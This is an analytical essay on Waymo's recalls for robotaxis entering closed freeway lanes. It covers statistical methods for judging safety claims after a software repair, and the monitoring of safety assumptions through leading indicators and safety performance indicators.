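Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the spring incursions caused no collisions or injuries, and Rivers reports the same for the autumn ones. But some of those lanes had crews or machinery in them.

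Waymo set different conditions for ending its two spring restrictions. In April it waited for measures that would make the cars more aware of freeway closures and better at responding to them. This suited the Phoenix incidents, where the work zones were planned and the company could in principle have known about them. Waymo had presumably eased that restriction by 18 May, or had never applied it to the Bay Area. In the Bay Area, the cars passed between the cones. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. It then set the stricter condition of waiting for a diagnosis.

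The thirteen spring incursions happened on only three days. If all seven Bay Area cars entered the same closure, the engineers had seven recordings of one layout, which is a narrow basis for a remedy meant to work on every freeway. In that case, using the fleet-wide alarm to block the road after the first incursion would have kept some of the other cars out if they arrived several minutes apart, but the filing doesn't include the times.

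In its original NHTSA filing of 17 June, Waymo promised only "software improvements" and extra operational protocols. Waymo was much more specific in the amended filing of 2 July but did not explain there how it had tested the new software. Freeway service began to return 37 days after the May restriction and nine days after the first cars received the update.

### What the June remedy changed and what failed later

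The June remedy combined a kind of restriction, a redesign of priorities and several ways of limiting harm after a mistake, so it was much more than a patch for gaps in cones.

| What changed in June | What the public record shows about the autumn |
|---|---|
| Operational changes to identify planned closures and keep cars out of them | Cars still reached closed lanes; nobody has published whether those closures were planned |
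| Better recognition of work zones | Official criticism of how the cars recognised closed lanes |
| Work zones take priority over other freeway hazards | Nothing on whether other hazards were present |
| The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a work zone | Cars continued driving in closed lanes; their speeds are not public |
| More scope for remote staff to help a car inside a work zone | Nothing on whether they did |

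The second row is based on a phrase that Wilkins attributes to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but the accompanying link goes to Waymo's recall report. The fourth comes from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), which reports Waymo's statement that a car may "enter and continue driving in" a closed lane. In June, Waymo had described cars driving "at speed". The new wording might mean that the cars now slow down as intended, or the change might not be significant.

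Most of the June measures depended on the car recognising the work zone. The new priorities can only protect a work zone that the software has detected. The lower speed and a further improvement in how the car responds to emergency vehicles applied when the car detected that it might be in one. Only the operational changes for planned closures clearly worked without recognition. If the car failed to recognise an unplanned closure, nearly all the measures could therefore fail, much as could happen in the invented freeway case. This is a reason to look for a cue that the next remedy could use without identifying cones and signs, though it doesn't prove that the autumn incidents happened that way.

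The 6 November update seems to have been another attempt to keep cars away from closures, judging by Waymo's phrase about reducing exposure. According to Waymo's dates, three cars entered coned-off lanes three days later. Avoidance can reduce the number of closures cars encounter, but it doesn't make them any better at handling an unexpected one.

A recurrence is a further failure of the same kind after a remedy was declared complete. The autumn incidents qualify, since every driverless vehicle had the new software by 29 June and the same top claim failed again. The incidents don't show which part of the remedy was at fault. The priorities may not have worked as designed, the patch may have been too narrow and worked only for the layouts Waymo studied, or the cars may have gone wrong in some new way. The engineers need to know which, but the decision to leave the freeway didn't have to wait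 for the answer, because the claim was false whichever explanation was right.

Sixth-generation cars make the two recalls harder to compare. The June recall covered only the fifth generation, because no other Waymo system could then drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall covers both generations, and Wilkins reports that the autumn incidents involved both. Waymo may have applied a remedy designed for one system to another with different sensors. The public record doesn't show how many of the eleven incidents involved each generation, or whether engineers had repeated the tests for the newer one.

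It is also unclear whether the June remedy reduced the rate of incursions per mile. Waymo counted 13 over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. If the cars covered the same freeway distance per day in both periods, the rate fell by about 20%. If they covered three times as much per day in the autumn, it fell by about 73%. Waymo hasn't published the mileage alongside the incidents. Even with the exact mileage, the estimate would have a wide margin of error because the incidents came in clusters.

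The reported autumn incidents begin more than three months after freeway service resumed. That gap may exist only because Waymo started counting on 1 October. If the summer was free of incursions, the remedy may have worked until something changed, such as a later software release, the move to sixth-generation cars, longer nights or different roadworks. The school-bus defect had appeared after a routine software release, so Waymo's engineers would have good reason to replay the October recordings with the June software.

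Even one of the dates is uncertain. Potter dates an incursion by three cars on Route 101 near Burlingame to 5 November, and the attempt to pass the Highway Patrol to the following day. Rivers gives 9 November for the three-car incident in the recall documents. These may be separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong. The date matters because an incident on 5 November can't show that an update on 6 November failed. Waymo has the cars' logs, so its date is probably more reliable.

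The DMV found "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrective measures had not fixed, while Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Both could be accurate if the cars passed thousands of closures correctly between incursions. But Waymo had already announced a remedy for this behaviour, so the DMV's description is more useful for deciding whether the safety claim still holds. California's order applied only inside the state, but the cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin had the same defect, so Waymo's nationwide withdrawal matched the problem better. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather evidence as long as they stay alert.

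### Whether the two priority defects share an assumption

Waymo's school-bus recall and its first closed-lane recall both involved one goal wrongly outranking another. Waymo told NHTSA that it had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, and in the school-bus case this sometimes outranked waiting for the bus. In the closed-lane case, on the freeway, avoiding some other hazard sometimes outranked staying out of the work zone. Both defects could stem from the same assumption that when two safety rules conflict, the software's ranking will produce the less dangerous action, even in combinations that nobody has tested. This is an inference, as Waymo has not described the defects as related.

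There is some evidence that the school-bus and freeway defects share an assumption. Both affected the fifth-generation system, both led a car to move when it should have stayed put or kept out, and Waymo changed the priorities both times. If they do share an assumption, Waymo could have found the freeway problem early by treating the school-bus failures as a warning about conflicts between rules in general. It fixed the school-bus priorities in November 2025, five months before the first Phoenix incident.

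The case against it is about as strong. Planning software chooses between goals, so engineers can describe almost any bad manoeuvre as a wrong priority, and the shared wording is weak evidence. The six Phoenix cars passed closure signs without any reported conflict with another hazard. Waymo's "and/or" doesn't make clear how many of the seven Bay Area cars had recognised the work zone at all. A car that hadn't recognised a lane closure could not have been ranking another goal above staying out of the lane.

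The school-bus defect may have more in common with Waymo's other November recall, which concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, and Rivers describes cars that failed to stay stopped. In both cases, a car stopped for a good reason and set off again while the reason still applied. The shared assumption would then be that the software keeps track of why the car is stopped. This is also an inference. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into school-bus passings, most of which happened after the update meant to fix the problem.

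Engineers with access to the software could test these explanations against each other. They could list 12 things a car must not do, such as crossing a closed railway line or driving onto a pavement, and pair each with ten pressures to do it, such as an approaching ambulance or a vehicle drifting into the car's lane. They could then run the resulting 120 conflicts in simulation on the software from before each fix. Failures across unrelated pairs would suggest a general problem with how the software ranks rules. If only the two known conflicts failed, the defects were probably separate. The engineers could test the idea about waiting by hiding the officer or the bus's stop arm for a few seconds and checking whether the car moves.

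If the general problem turned out to be real, the simplest redesign would be to make certain prohibitions outrank every other goal, but that would go too far for closed lanes. A car about to hit a stalled truck may do less harm by swerving into an empty closed lane, as a careful human driver might. The software therefore needs to weigh the danger of staying in its lane against the danger of entering the closed one, and the safety case has to state which hazards justify entering it. The tests should include runs with workers in the closed lane and runs with it empty.

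## How much confidence to restore after a fix

After a repair passes its tests, the company has to decide how strong a safety claim it can now make. Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again within months of the June remedy. For a rare failure, even months of trouble-free driving can be weak evidence that a repair has worked.

### The basic mileage calculation

Suppose the invented freeway company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars enter closed lanes at most once per million miles. If the true rate were exactly one per million, the chance of driving m million miles without a failure would be e^(−m). This falls to 5% at m = 3.0, so the company needs 3.0 million miles without a failure. If one failure happens along the way, it needs enough miles that a car at the limit would have only a 5% chance of failing once or not at all:

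e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

With one failure, the required distance is 4.74 million miles. It rises to 6.30 million with two failures and 7.75 million with three. A fleet of 200 cars that each drive 200 freeway miles a day would cover 3.0 million miles in 75 days. After one week, the fleet would have a 76% chance of having had no failures even if its cars' failure rate were exactly at the limit.

As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean record over that distance would be at most 5%. The 95% figure is not the probability that the claim is true.

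The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, independent failures, and no change in the cars or their surroundings. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, calls a single rate for all driving conditions clearly implausible. Suppose the freeway cars fail 0.2 times per million miles by day and 3 times by night. With 10% of their miles at night, the overall rate is 0.48 per million. If the company then lifts a restriction and the night share rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 1.32 and the claim no longer holds, even though the day and night rates haven't changed. Popov would estimate a rate for each condition and weight it by the share of miles driven in that condition. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-related components that use machine learning, also uses a separate failure probability for each situation.

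The assumption that test results are independent is easier to relax. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derived cautious reliability bounds that account for engineers' doubts about independence. These bounds apply when the tests reveal no failures, so they don't directly cover a record that includes a failure.

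### What to do with the old record

A repair violates the assumption that the system stays the same, because the cars drove the earlier miles with different software. The company could keep those miles but drop the failure from the count, drop both and start from zero, or keep both.

Striking out each failure once its cause is fixed can make software look safer than it is, because every failure leads to a fix and so no failure ever counts. There is a reason to strike out a failure if engineers have removed its cause without side effects, since that fault can't cause another failure and the miles driven are still evidence about the rest of the software. But suppose the software contains 1,000 faults, each causing one failure per 333 million miles, so that together they cause three per million miles. Over 3 million miles the company sees about nine failures, fixes nine faults perfectly and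 strikes out all nine failures. With no failures left on the record, it can claim at most one failure per million miles, but the true rate has fallen only from 3.00 to 2.97 per million miles.

*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* advises against counting miles driven before a safety-relevant change, though Koopman, Kane and Black accept that rigorous engineering analysis might justify keeping some of them. Restarting the count at zero also discards earlier failures, which makes it less strict than it looks. Cars with a failure rate exactly at the limit have a 5% chance of passing each 3.0-million-mile test. If the company keeps making repairs that leave that rate unchanged, and restarts the test each time, it has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

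Keeping both the failure and the miles driven before the repair in the data means assuming that the repair made no difference. The company gets no credit for a good fix, but it also can't remove a failure from the data by explaining what caused it.

### Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules

Littlewood and Wright studied this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), after one of them took part in discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility had offered to show with 99% confidence, separately from licensing, that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. That takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, one proposal was to fix the fault and run the same test again, which was thought to be conservative because it gave no credit for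 earlier successes.

Repeating the original test of 4,602 demands after a fix isn't always enough. With one failure counted, the software needs 6,635 demands in total. If it fails on demand 1,000, it has to pass another 5,635, which is more than the original test. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more.

Littlewood and Wright disliked this second result, because failing a test should never make the next one easier. They also thought that a bound on the failure rate answered the wrong question. A regulator who is 99% sure that the rate is below the limit still doesn't know how bad it might be in the remaining 1% of cases. They preferred to require a stated chance of getting through a future period without a failure. If all failure rates seem equally likely at the start, and the system has failed j times in t miles, the chance of no failure in the next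 t₀ miles is

(t / (t + t₀))^(j + 1)

After 3.0 million failure-free miles, the freeway company has a 95% chance of driving the next 158,000 miles without a failure. If one failure has occurred, it needs 6.08 million miles in total for the same chance over the same distance. The table compares the four approaches.

| Miles driven when the failure occurs (millions) | Strike it out | Start from zero | Keep it in the count | Require a prediction |
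|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 4.24 | 5.58 |
| 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 4.33 |
| 2.90 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.84 | 3.18 |

The last four columns show how many million more failure-free miles the company needs. The prediction rule is the strictest in every row. It always requires more than 3.0 million new miles, so it should satisfy even someone who thinks the old miles are worthless.

Littlewood and Wright gave no credit for the repair because nobody can say how much the removed fault had contributed to the failure rate. Their limited evidence suggested that such contributions vary by several orders of magnitude and can be tiny. They admitted that their rules were still not conservative enough in one respect, because they had no model for a bad fix, which could make the software far less reliable. They also assumed that demands are independent, which is more plausible for a reactor,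 where emergencies are far apart, than for several cars that reach the same work zone in one night.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

These rules use only the car's record, but in practice the engineers have also inspected the code, analysed the hazards and built similar systems. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it normally requires engineers to give a probability to every possible failure rate (a complete prior distribution), which few could justify.

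Researchers including Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and Peter Bishop developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate meets our design goal". The method then finds, among all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, give the example of a self-driving car with a design goal of one fatal event per 10 billion miles. Its engineers are 90% confident that it meets the goal, and want to be 95% confident that it has at most one per 100 million, roughly the rate for human drivers. The least favourable prior places 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the one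 per 100 million limit. The odds of the claim being true therefore start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 75.5 million miles without a fatality. The basic calculation would require 300 million. The whole reduction comes from the engineers' initial 90% confidence, so they need good evidence for it.

A failure can quickly erase that advantage. If the freeway company has a design goal of one incursion per 100 million miles, a limit of one per million and the same 90% confidence, it needs only about 0.75 million failure-free miles. But an incursion is 100 times as likely at the limit as at the goal. If the engineers consider only those two rates, one incursion raises the total to about 5.4 million miles, more than the 4.74 million they would need with no prior knowledge. The fully conservative method counts a failure even more heavily against the system, because "meets the goal"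 also includes rates so low that a failure would be almost impossible.

Popov calls the method "brittle" for this reason. In a hypothetical example, five cars had two accidents in 500 miles. The starting assumptions implied one or two, yet the conservative estimate became too pessimistic to be useful. With no accidents, the estimate was slightly more optimistic than the one from Popov's own model, which separates driving conditions, so a cautious prior can't make up for leaving those conditions out.

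### When the new version is supposed to be better

A repair produces a new version that engineers believe is better than the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved that using what engineers know about the old version as their starting belief about the new one can be too optimistic, even if they are certain that the new version is no worse.

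In one example, the old system has an expected failure probability of about one in 1,000, and the new one passes 100,000 tests. Using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new system gives an expected failure probability of about 0.9 in 100,000 after the tests. The most pessimistic prior under which the new system is certainly no worse than the old one gives 2.6 in 100,000, nearly three times as much. Passing every test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the improvement may have turned a very unreliable system, which the tests would have exposed, into a mediocre one that usually passes them.

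Engineers can't usually be certain of an improvement anyway. Salako, Strigini and Zhao suggest basing their confidence on how often similar fixes have made similar systems worse. One of their formulas applies when the engineers are 95% confident that the new car is no worse than the old one and 90% confident that each version meets its goal. With the same fatality limit and design goal as before, it gives these figures:

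| Fatality-free miles by the old version | Fatality-free miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Clean miles driven by the old version increase confidence in the new one up to a point, then reduce it. The least favourable prior gives a 5% chance that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly over the limit. More clean miles by the old version make this possibility relatively more likely, and only evidence from the new version can disprove it. An engineer who finds this absurd presumably knows something that the stated beliefs leave out, such as that the repair was too small to ruin an excellent system. The engineer could add that knowledge as a further constraint.

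These results assume that neither version has failed, so they fit a preventive upgrade better than a repair after a failure in service. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of reusing either all of the old evidence or none of it. In its example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work, and nobody seems to have established a comparable figure for a repaired car.

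Bishop and colleagues developed a related approach for gradual deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it as "confidence bootstrapping". The company limits each stage of deployment to the distance over which its existing evidence predicts safe operation, then uses the results to justify the next stage. Under Littlewood and Wright's simpler formula, 1 million failure-free miles since a repair would give a 95% chance of no failure in about the next 53,000 miles. The freeway company could let the fleet drive that far and recalculate, instead of returning every car to full service at once.

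### Kinds of failure not yet seen

Even a perfect repair removes only the kind of failure that prompted it. Koopman, Kane and Black expect self-driving cars to meet a "heavy tail" of rare situations, meaning very many kinds of situation that each hardly ever occur. Some look unremarkable to a person, such as a light haze that confuses the car's sensors. Fixing the resulting failures one by one may barely improve safety, as with the 1,000 small faults above.

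Simulation doesn't remove the problem, because engineers still have to know which situations to simulate. If they rerun the same scenarios and fix faults until the car passes, they have shown only that it has none of the faults those scenarios can reveal. Software testers call this the "pesticide paradox".

A company can estimate how much of the danger comes from kinds it hasn't seen with a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose the freeway company has recorded 40 incidents and sorted them by kind, and 15 of the kinds have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

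kinds seen exactly once / total incidents = 15 / 40 = 37.5%

Fifteen of the 40 incidents in the record are of a kind that appears only once, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 39.

If the 40 incidents happened over 8 million miles, the rate is five per million miles. A repair that perfectly fixes a kind of failure that caused four of them would lower the rate to 4.5. Kinds of failure not yet seen account for about 1.9 incidents per million miles, nearly four times as many as the repair removed. The company would still expect those incidents even if it perfectly fixed every kind on its list, so it couldn't claim a limit of one per million miles.

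With only 40 incidents, the 37.5% estimate could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points or more. It also depends on how the company sorts the incidents. If "gap in the cones" and "fallen cones" are separate kinds, more kinds will have occurred only once than if both are "badly marked closure". The company should set its categories before it counts, grouping incidents that a single repair could cover. Six cars entering the same closure should count as one incident, because otherwise a kind seen in only one place looks well known. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the new kinds will be.

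The records have to show what type of failure occurred. A car can miss a closed lane or brake for a closure that isn't there, and assessors can't tell which happened if the log only records "failure". Salako and Muhammad studied software that makes yes-or-no safety decisions and found that logs without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

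Koopman, Kane and Black suggest that a company with an immature system could argue that it will catch and fix each new kind of problem at the near-miss stage, before anyone is hurt. This only works if new kinds of problem appear in one car at a time. A fault that appears across the fleet when the clocks change, or in a regional flood, could cause many accidents before anyone can install a fix. The company would have to limit how many cars such an event could affect, as well as ensure that its engineers respond quickly.

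### Gradual revision or immediate refutation

After the repair, the company needs a rule for how new results change its confidence. It could adjust its confidence gradually as successes and failures accumulate, or cut it sharply as soon as a safety performance indicator shows a violation.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses the gradual approach. It represents belief about each safeguard's probability of success with a beta distribution, and updates it by adding new successes and failures to the old ones. The example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, with a safeguard that disconnects its vision system when that system malfunctions. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Its indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations. When it fails in four of ten, the estimate falls only to 30 out of 42, or 71.4%. The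 calculated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises by about half but stays in the "low" risk category.

The mild response was reasonable here, even though there were twice as many failures as permitted. A safeguard that works 75% of the time fails 2.5 times in ten on average, and has a 47% chance of failing more than twice in ten even if nothing has changed. A company that withdrew its claim at every breach of this indicator would often be reacting to chance. How engineers choose a threshold therefore matters as much as the rule they apply when the system crosses it.

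Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, wanted a violation to have an immediate effect. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, they are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

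The method groups new observations into windows and updates the opinion in two steps. First, it merges the new evidence with the old, which for these opinions means adding the counts. Second, it moves some of the belief into disbelief, in proportion to how strongly the window counts against the claim. If a window has no violations, only the first step applies, so confidence recovers slowly.

Suppose the repaired freeway cars recognised 98 of 100 closures in time during testing, then missed two of the next ten in service. Under the gradual rule, the estimate falls from 98% to 96.4% (106 of 110). Under the other rule, belief starts at 98/102, or 0.96, and merging the counts lowers it to 106/112, or 0.95. Disbelief for the new window of ten closures is 2/12, or one-sixth. If the second step moves one-sixth of the belief, belief drops to 0.79.

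| | Gradual revision: estimated success rate | Immediate refutation: belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| After testing | 98.0% | 0.96 |
| After ten closures, two of them missed | 96.4% | 0.79 |
| After ten more, none missed | 96.7% | 0.81 |
| Successive closures without a miss needed to return to the starting value | 90 | about 490 |

The penalty makes two failures count as heavily as about 20. That may suit a company deciding whether to keep its cars on the freeway, because a missed warning may kill someone, while a false alarm loses the company some business. But 0.79 does not estimate how often the cars recognise closures, and nobody should use it to calculate how many incursions to expect.

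Each rule has a weakness that a company could exploit. Under gradual revision, a long record hides new failures. If the cars had recognised 9,800 of 10,000 closures, missing two of the next ten would leave the estimate at 98.0%, even if a software update the day before had caused both misses. Under immediate refutation, a larger window reduces the effect of misses. Two misses move a sixth of the belief in a window of ten, but only about a fiftieth in a window of 100. The company should therefore fix the window size before it sees any results, and restart the count for the gradual estimate when the software changes.

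Neither rule suits a claim that something never happens, because after one counterexample a belief of 0.79 in it would be meaningless.

The evidence for both methods is thin. Denney and Pai worked through numerical examples with made-up data. The preliminary version of their software tool carried forward only the average of each estimate, discarding the uncertainty around it. Herd and Heinemann tested their method in a driving simulator, on a machine-learning system that detects traffic cones. In its original tests, the system had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. They counted a violation whenever it missed at least half the nearby cones in a video frame, and updated the opinion every ten frames. As designed, belief fell when violations occurred and recovered slowly afterwards. The simulator provided the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have. The method also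 assumes that successive windows of frames are independent, but they often show the same cones. Neither evaluation tested whether a company using the method would withdraw a false claim sooner or prevent any accidents.

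## Monitoring assumptions before they cause a failure

The invented freeway company didn't know that road crews leave gaps in their lines of cones until one of its cars drove through one. By then the fleet had probably passed many similar gaps while driving in other lanes. The cameras would have recorded those gaps, but nobody was looking for them.

To catch a false assumption early, the company has to name an observation that would show it to be false, such as a gap wide enough for a car. It needs an owner who collects the figures and can act on them, and a threshold for action, because one gap in 1,000 closures may be tolerable. It should also decide in advance how it will respond, because managers who are about to lose money can usually find reasons to doubt a measurement.

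### Assumption-based planning

The American research institute RAND worked out much of this for US Army planners who were trying to look as far as 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan and asks which assumptions it depends on. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the planning period. In a later book of the same name, Dewar calls important assumptions "load-bearing" and gives the example of a dinner for two. The guest's availability is load-bearing on any evening, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.

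Planners define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is weakening. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, as when the freeway company asks the road agency to inspect its crews' cones. A hedging action, such as hiring extra remote staff, prepares for the assumption to fail.

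A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues describe an exercise in which the Army considered the possibility that the United Nations would take over its leading role in peacekeeping. Neither one UN intervention nor three in the next four conflicts would have shown that this was happening. Planners have to decide beforehand how many interventions would be enough.

Dewar and colleagues' best example comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended partly on European countries continuing to limit Soviet gas and oil to 35% of their markets. Shell's planners listed people who might lead an opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser in 1985, and the limit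 was still in place in 1993, so the signpost gave years of warning. But this is a single success chosen in hindsight, and Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works.

### Leveson's leading indicators

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) brought these ideas into safety engineering. Its leading indicators are warning signs that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak. To find the assumptions, engineers start with a hazard, such as two aircraft flying too close together, and list the safety rules that prevent it. They then work out who or what enforces each rule, how that control could fail, and what the designers assumed would stop it from failing.

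The designers of TCAS, an airborne collision-warning system, assumed that pilots would obey it over a ground controller, that airlines would train them to do so, and that two controllers would be on duty. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Leveson reports that the control centre had been breaking the staffing assumption at night for a while, and that the training assumption had long been false. Apparently nobody was checking that the training took place. Checking duty rosters and training records would have exposed both problems without an accident.

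Leveson wants each indicator listed with the assumption it tests, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption has failed. She would sometimes have an independent group do the checking, because project managers are under pressure to keep going. The 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, shows why. Before the leak, operators turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. An audit two years earlier had listed many of the plant's faults, but the company never made sure that anyone fixed them.

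She would also monitor any assumption that could plausibly fail, without estimating how likely that is. Boeing had assumed one battery failure per 10 million flight hours on its 787, but two occurred in the first 52,000. At the assumed rate, the chance of two or more failures that early was about 1 in 74,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

Nearly anything could fail, so the list may become too long to use. An early version of Leveson's approach, applied to a new NASA safety organisation, produced 250 risks. She says that most of them needed no continual checking, because other measures could handle them. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, the space shuttle programme had been collecting 600 metrics a month, none of which helped to predict the accident.

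Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a working drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff. The managers adopted 14, but Leveson doesn't report whether monitoring them prevented any contamination.

### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) connected monitoring to the safety argument. Engineers identify the argument's weak points, monitor them in service, analyse the results, and change the system, the argument or both in response. According to *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), in the traditional approach, having to update an argument after the system enters service means that the argument was invalid to begin with. A dynamic safety case treats such updates as normal maintenance.

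Denney and Pai mainly want to catch "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax their safeguards and take the lack of accidents as proof that this is safe. In their runway example, the safeguard fails more often because operators let the vision system run longer before disconnecting it. If they also delay the emergency brake, the calculated chance of an aircraft leaving the runway reaches 15 times the approved level, although none has yet done so. Denney and Pai insist on counting violations against the original requirement even after operators relax the rule, which the operators at Bhopal did not do.

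### Safety performance indicators

For self-driving cars, the usual tool for monitoring assumptions is the safety performance indicator (SPI). Philip Koopman's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a value, measured rather than derived from theory, whose comparison with a threshold supports or falsifies a claim in the safety case.

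A metric needs a threshold to show whether the safety case still holds. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians, that may be harmless in a car whose other sensors detect them, but deadly in one that relies on the camera. The metric also needs to be tied to a claim in the safety case. Passengers like a car that corners smoothly, but smoothness is only a measure of product quality unless the safety case makes a claim about cornering.

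An SPI also differs from an alarm inside the car. If the company accepts one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, it needs records from the whole fleet, not just the car involved, to judge whether an incident falls within that rate or is part of a trend.

Engineers can monitor almost anything in the safety case. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives examples such as how often a car comes too close to pedestrians, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects inspectors find in maintenance. To choose what to monitor, engineers can use Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's approach, in which they challenge each claim in the argument, ask what evidence would support the challenge, and monitor for that evidence.

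UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). According to Fratrik and Nneji (2020), these check whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether data from the road look as expected. A company can't rely only on lagging indicators, such as crash counts, which reveal a problem after the harm. The standard also requires leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. When the company changes the software, it must consider whether the indicators need to change too.

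Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a breached SPI means the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when no SPI is breached. (For a claim about a rate, even a breach may be due to chance.) They therefore set out an argument for why a set of SPIs would keep a safety case valid. It needs three sub-claims: that the SPIs cover enough of the safety case, that the company collects and analyses breaches in time, and that its responses work.

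Ratiu and colleagues then looked for ways their own argument could fail and proposed "meta-SPIs" to detect those failures. One is an accident that no lower-level indicator warned of, which shows poor coverage. Another is a second breach of the same indicator before engineers have finished analysing the first, which calls for immediate emergency measures. Waymo's closed-lane incidents in Phoenix fit this description, because the same error occurred in five more cars before the company began its review. A third is a breach that recurs after the response, as happened on the freeways that autumn. Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and had not yet validated the meta-SPIs.

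### An indicator for the freeway company

Suppose the freeway company has improved its software and now assumes that crews rarely leave a gap wider than 15 metres. It could specify an indicator like this:

| Part of the indicator | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | After detecting a work zone, the car stays out of closed lanes |
| Metric | Share of closures with a gap wider than 15 metres, counting each closure once however many cars pass it |
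| Threshold | 2%, checked after every 100 closures |
| Owner | A safety manager who can restrict the fleet without anyone's permission |
| Response to three or four such closures in 100 | Engineers review the recordings within three days |
| Response to five or more | From that day, cars avoid every stretch of freeway with a reported work zone |

The 2% follows from how much risk the company accepts. Its cars meet 1,000 closures a year, and in simulation they drive through about one in 20 wide gaps. If the company accepts one incursion a year from this cause, it can tolerate 20 closures with wide gaps, or 2% of the total.

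The two responses allow for chance variation. If the true share is exactly 2%, 32% of batches of 100 will contain three or more such closures, and 5% will contain five or more. Restricting the fleet at three would therefore often be unnecessary. If the share has tripled to 6%, a batch has a 72% chance of containing five or more, so the company would probably notice within about five weeks.

Suppose six closures in one batch have wide gaps. The safety manager restricts the fleet that afternoon. The recordings show that five of the six belong to one contractor, whose crews open the line of cones for their trucks at the end of each shift. Engineers simulate a car in the lane beside each gap, and in two of the simulations the car drives into the closed lane. They now know the claim is false for some real layouts, and can begin a repair before any real car has entered a closed lane. Meanwhile,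 the company can narrow the restriction to that contractor's sites, provided the other recordings show no similar problem.

The metric has a serious weakness because the cars can only record closures they recognise. If a lorry has flattened all the cones, the closure may never appear in the data. Someone should regularly compare the cars' records with the road agency's list. If the agency lists 120 closures on roads the fleet used and the cars recorded 100, the other 20 need attention first.

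### Continuous assurance in cars and AI models

Recent research tries to make such monitoring part of the safety case from the start. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats the safety argument for an automated vehicle as a series of revisions that continues after launch. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking three activities that earlier work mostly handled separately: proving properties of the design mathematically, monitoring the system in operation, and later updating the safety argument.

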